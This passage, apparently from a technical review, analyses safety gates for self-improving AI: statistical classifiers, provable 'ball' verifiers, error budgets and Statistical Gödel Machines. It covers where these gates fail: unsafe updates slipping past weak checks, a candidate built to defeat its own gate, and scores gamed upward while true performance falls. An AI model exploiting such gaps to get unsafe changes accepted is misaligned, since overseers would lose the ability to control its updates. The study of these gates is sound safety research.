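For example, suppose the measurements follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. With $a=3$, $\beta$ is 2/3 and $C$ is about 2.7, so making $f$ eight times smaller makes the bound on $t$ four times smaller. If $f_n$ falls like $1/n^2$, the bound on $t_n$ falls like $1/n^{4/3}$, so the bounds have a finite sum. With $f_n=0.05/[n(n+1)]$, the best possible gate accepts a safe change 17% of the time at the first attempt and 1% at the tenth. Even if every proposal were safe, it would accept only about 0.6 changes on average over an endless run.

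### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes overlap, which means that safe changes never produce a measurement that unsafe changes cannot. For a schedule $f_n=c/n^p$ with $p>1$, the integral above must also be finite for some $a>p/(p-1)$. The two distributions must stay the same throughout. An extension lets them change as long as their separation stays below a fixed ceiling. (It states the condition on the schedule as $p>a$, but its proof needs $p\beta>1$, which means $p>a/(a-1)$.)

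Scrivens acknowledges that the proof fails for schedules whose rates shrink more slowly, such as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, and that a gate may then meet both conditions. He considers these schedules an edge case, but Sengupta's gate for agent harnesses allocates its error budget in almost exactly this way.

A second theorem covers every schedule over a fixed number of changes. If the false-acceptance rates add up to $B$ over $N$ changes, the gate accepts the most safe changes when the rate is $B/N$ for every change. With a separation of one standard deviation and $B=1$, it accepts at most 87 safe changes over a million changes. With $B=0.05$, the limit is about 8. Scrivens compares the 87 with the 500,000 accepted by a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes.

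These limits apply to a gate that cannot collect more evidence. Scrivens argues that adaptive gates and combinations of classifiers face the same bound, which is right if they use the same measurements. But a safety test can run the candidate on more cases, and the separation grows with the square root of the number of cases. In the example with a million changes, a separation of 4.75 standard deviations would let the gate accept half of the safe changes at the same false-acceptance rate, matching the verifier's 500,000. Reaching that separation takes about 23 times as much data per change.

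### Accepting only what is provably safe

Scrivens's verifier works on a controller that steers a robot around obstacles. Suppose that on a fixed set of routes, the current controller always stays at least $m$ from every obstacle, and that moving its parameters by a distance $r$ shifts the robot's path by at most $Lr$. Every controller closer than $m/L$ to the current one then avoids all the obstacles on those routes. The gate accepts exactly these controllers, so it makes no false acceptances and needs no error budget.

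This gate is also a classifier, since it measures one distance and compares it with a threshold. The theorem does not apply to it because only safe changes can fall inside the ball of radius $m/L$, so the overlap assumption fails for this measurement. That guarantee depends on knowing how the system behaves near its current parameters. The proof covers only the chosen routes, and whether they represent the robot's future work is again a statistical question.

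A system confined to one ball can accept changes forever without getting far from where it started. To go further, it must pick a new centre, check the controller there and compute a new radius. Scrivens calls this process ball chaining.

### The experiments

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a controller with 240 parameters. The classifiers predicted safety from the parameters or features computed from them, and all 18 failed the two conditions. One neural network accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. A version that retrained every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42.

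The parameters carried little information about safety. On three other simulated robots, safe and unsafe changes were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart. At a separation of 0.09, the best possible gate with a 5% false-acceptance rate accepts 6% of safe changes.

However, these failures hardly test the theorem. Most of the classifiers used a fixed threshold, so their false-acceptance rate stayed roughly constant and its sum had to grow without limit. In a synthetic test with a separation of two standard deviations, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it counted as a failure for the same reason. A more direct test would tighten the threshold on a schedule and count how many safe changes were still accepted.

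The comparison also favours the ball verifier because it was tested on changes about 30 times smaller than those used for the classifiers. It accepted all 500 without error, but all 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. In a separate comparison using changes of the larger size, the verifier accepted none. Two older methods made no errors there when they could simulate each new controller in full, and they accepted 37 and 78 safe changes. On the 240-parameter controller, full simulation takes 0.41 seconds per check, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for the ball.

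Chaining raised the reward in all five runs on a simulated arm without a false acceptance. After Scrivens added obstacles, one of five runs had six false acceptances in 400 checks. In a representative run, the margin shrank as the arm improved, so the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005 and the reward stopped rising. Verification can therefore also stop improvement, because a system close to its limits has little room for provably safe changes.

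False acceptances are possible because $L$ often has to be estimated. Scrivens reports proven values of $L$ for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, he estimated $L$ from sampled perturbations and multiplied the estimate by five. The ball accepted 158 of 200 training steps without a safety check, and the other 42 all passed a check with ten adversarial prompts. With a stricter check of 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checked steps failed, and the final model was unsafe by that standard. Scrivens says the guarantee does not depend on which check is used, but this result makes that hard to believe.

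### Two limits that do not come from the budget

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate that always finishes, including a verifier, can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

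This does not stop improvement, because a gate may be allowed to miss some improvements, as statistical tests and ball verifiers both do. Full guarantees hold again if the score uses a bounded evaluation and the number of proposals is finite, but they apply only to that score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises the bounded score every time while true performance falls.

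Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study learning instead of testing. If a system can enlarge the family of models it chooses from with no limit on the family's complexity, no amount of training data guarantees a nearly optimal choice for every data distribution. A test on fresh data remains valid for a frozen candidate of any complexity, but the system may have few good candidates to test.

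### When the evidence per test has a ceiling

Wu and colleagues, who proposed Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM), prove a narrower result about repeated testing. Suppose that no possible set of test results is more than $C$ times as likely for the actual candidate as for one with no gain. If attempt $k$ accepts a candidate with no gain with probability at most $\alpha_k$, it accepts the actual candidate with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. Adding up the attempts gives

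$$\mathbb E[\text{number of acceptances}]\;\le\;C\sum_k\alpha_k\;\le\;C\delta .$$

For example, suppose each test compares two versions on ten cases, with no ties. If the versions are equally good, a given version wins all ten with probability 1/1,024. With $\alpha_k=0.05/[k(k+1)]$, the seventh test requires a p-value of at most 1/1,120, so from then on even ten wins out of ten are not enough to pass.

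With up to 512 cases per test, the same argument gives $C=2^{512}$, and the limit on the expected number of acceptances has 153 digits. The theorem still implies that acceptances eventually end, but it gives no useful estimate of when.

Lifetime error control alone does not imply the result. A lifetime guarantee limits how often the gate accepts candidates that are no better than the current version, but it does not determine how often the gate accepts better ones. A learner that collects more data for later tests has no fixed $C$, so it can keep accepting improvements while its total error stays below 5%.

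Lifetime control can hold even if the levels have an infinite sum. SGM uses up a share of the error budget on every attempt, but an operator could use up a share only when a candidate fails and reuse it after a success. Before the first false acceptance, every candidate that is no better has failed and used up its share. The levels used on such candidates, up to and including the first to pass, therefore add up to at most $\delta$, so the probability of any false acceptance is also at most $\delta$. If 100 of the first 999 attempts failed, attempt 1,000 would use the 101st share instead of the 1,000th. This would reduce $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which largely determines how much data a test needs, from 16.8 to 12.2.

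### What later tests cost

With $\alpha_k=0.05/[k(k+1)]$, $\ln(1/\alpha_k)$ rises from 3.7 at the first attempt to 7.7 at the tenth and 16.8 at the thousandth. A betting test has to reach this log-wealth, so its average length for the same gain grows about 4.6-fold over a thousand attempts. In the earlier example of a candidate that is 4 percentage points more accurate, the average test grows from about 540 cases to 2,470. By the millionth attempt, the test is 8.3 times its original length.

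For a fixed-sample Hoeffding test on score differences between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is enough to detect a gain of $\mu$ with probability $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the chance of missing it:

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\alpha_k}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\beta}\right)^2 .$$

The second term does not depend on the attempt number. The sample required for a 90% chance of detection grows only 2.7-fold between the first attempt and the thousandth.

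If the sample size cannot grow, the test misses more and more improvements. Wu and colleagues calculate this effect for a gain of 0.10 in their second set of simulations, where a test can use at most 512 cases.

| Error level | Chance of passing SGM's test | Limit for any test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First attempt | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Tenth attempt | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth attempt | 1.0% | 4.0% |

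Replacing SGM's oversized fixed bet with a mixture of six bets, including small ones, weakened the test further, leaving a 1.7% chance of passing at the tenth attempt. The operator would need about three times as many cases to restore the best test's 73% chance at that attempt.

### Smaller gains

Shrinking gains are a more serious obstacle than the budget, because the data needed grow with the inverse square of the gain. If the candidate above gained 0.4 points instead of 4, and the two versions still disagreed on 12% of cases, the first attempt would take about 55,000 cases instead of 540. This hundredfold increase would occur even if every test had a full 5% error level.

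Gains must eventually shrink if the score has a maximum. A model with 60% accuracy can make at most 40 successive gains of one percentage point, however good the gate is. A system can make infinitely many strict improvements only if nearly all of them are tiny, so Scrivens's second condition is a poor measure of useful progress on a bounded score.

Cai and colleagues likewise find that confirming improvements near the maximum score can require ever more evaluation. Their two-gate rule for harness edits can also stop before the maximum, because it counts the whole allowed change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss. Suppose an agent solves 95% of its tasks, the allowed change is 4 points and the evaluation errors total 3 points. The rule can approve further edits only at scores below $100-0.95\times4-3=93.2\%$, so it has already stopped approving them. Their version of the rule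 that measures the losses directly can go further.

Before running larger tests, an operator should find out why approvals have stopped. Cai and colleagues suggest generating extra edits and estimating how often they meet the requirements. If few do, the proposer needs to be improved. If many do but they seldom pass the tests, the tests need more data.

### Renewing the budget

An operator can also restore the budget at regular intervals, such as every year. The table compares several ten-year plans with 12 tests a year, using the candidate with the 4-point gain. A shrinking schedule divides each budget in proportion to $1/[k(k+1)]$.

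| Plan | Limit on the chance of any false acceptance in ten years | Average cases per test |
|---|---|---|
| One 5% budget, shrinking schedule | 5% | 1,570 |
| One 5% budget, split evenly over 120 tests | 5% | 1,150 |
| New 5% budget each year, shrinking schedule | 40% | 960 |
| New 5% budget each year, split evenly over 12 tests | 40% | 810 |
| 5% for every test | 99.8% | 440 |

Renewing the error budget each year gives up the 5% lifetime limit. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the budget does not preserve the original guarantee without a separate argument.

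In return, renewal saves about 30% of the cases if the operator splits the budgets evenly. Planning the number of tests in advance saves almost as much compared with a shrinking schedule and keeps the lifetime limit. Renewal is therefore most useful when nobody can predict the number of tests, or when a thorough outside review at the end of each period can catch and reverse bad updates.

Renewing the budget before every test means using the same error level each time, as Feng and colleagues do in their rule that compares each update with the latest approved version. That rule does not limit the error rate over a series of updates.

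If the error budget is renewed each year, each guarantee needs a stable population only for that year. But renewing the budget does not make old evidence current, and Wu and colleagues note that dividing time into periods does not by itself solve the problem of drift.
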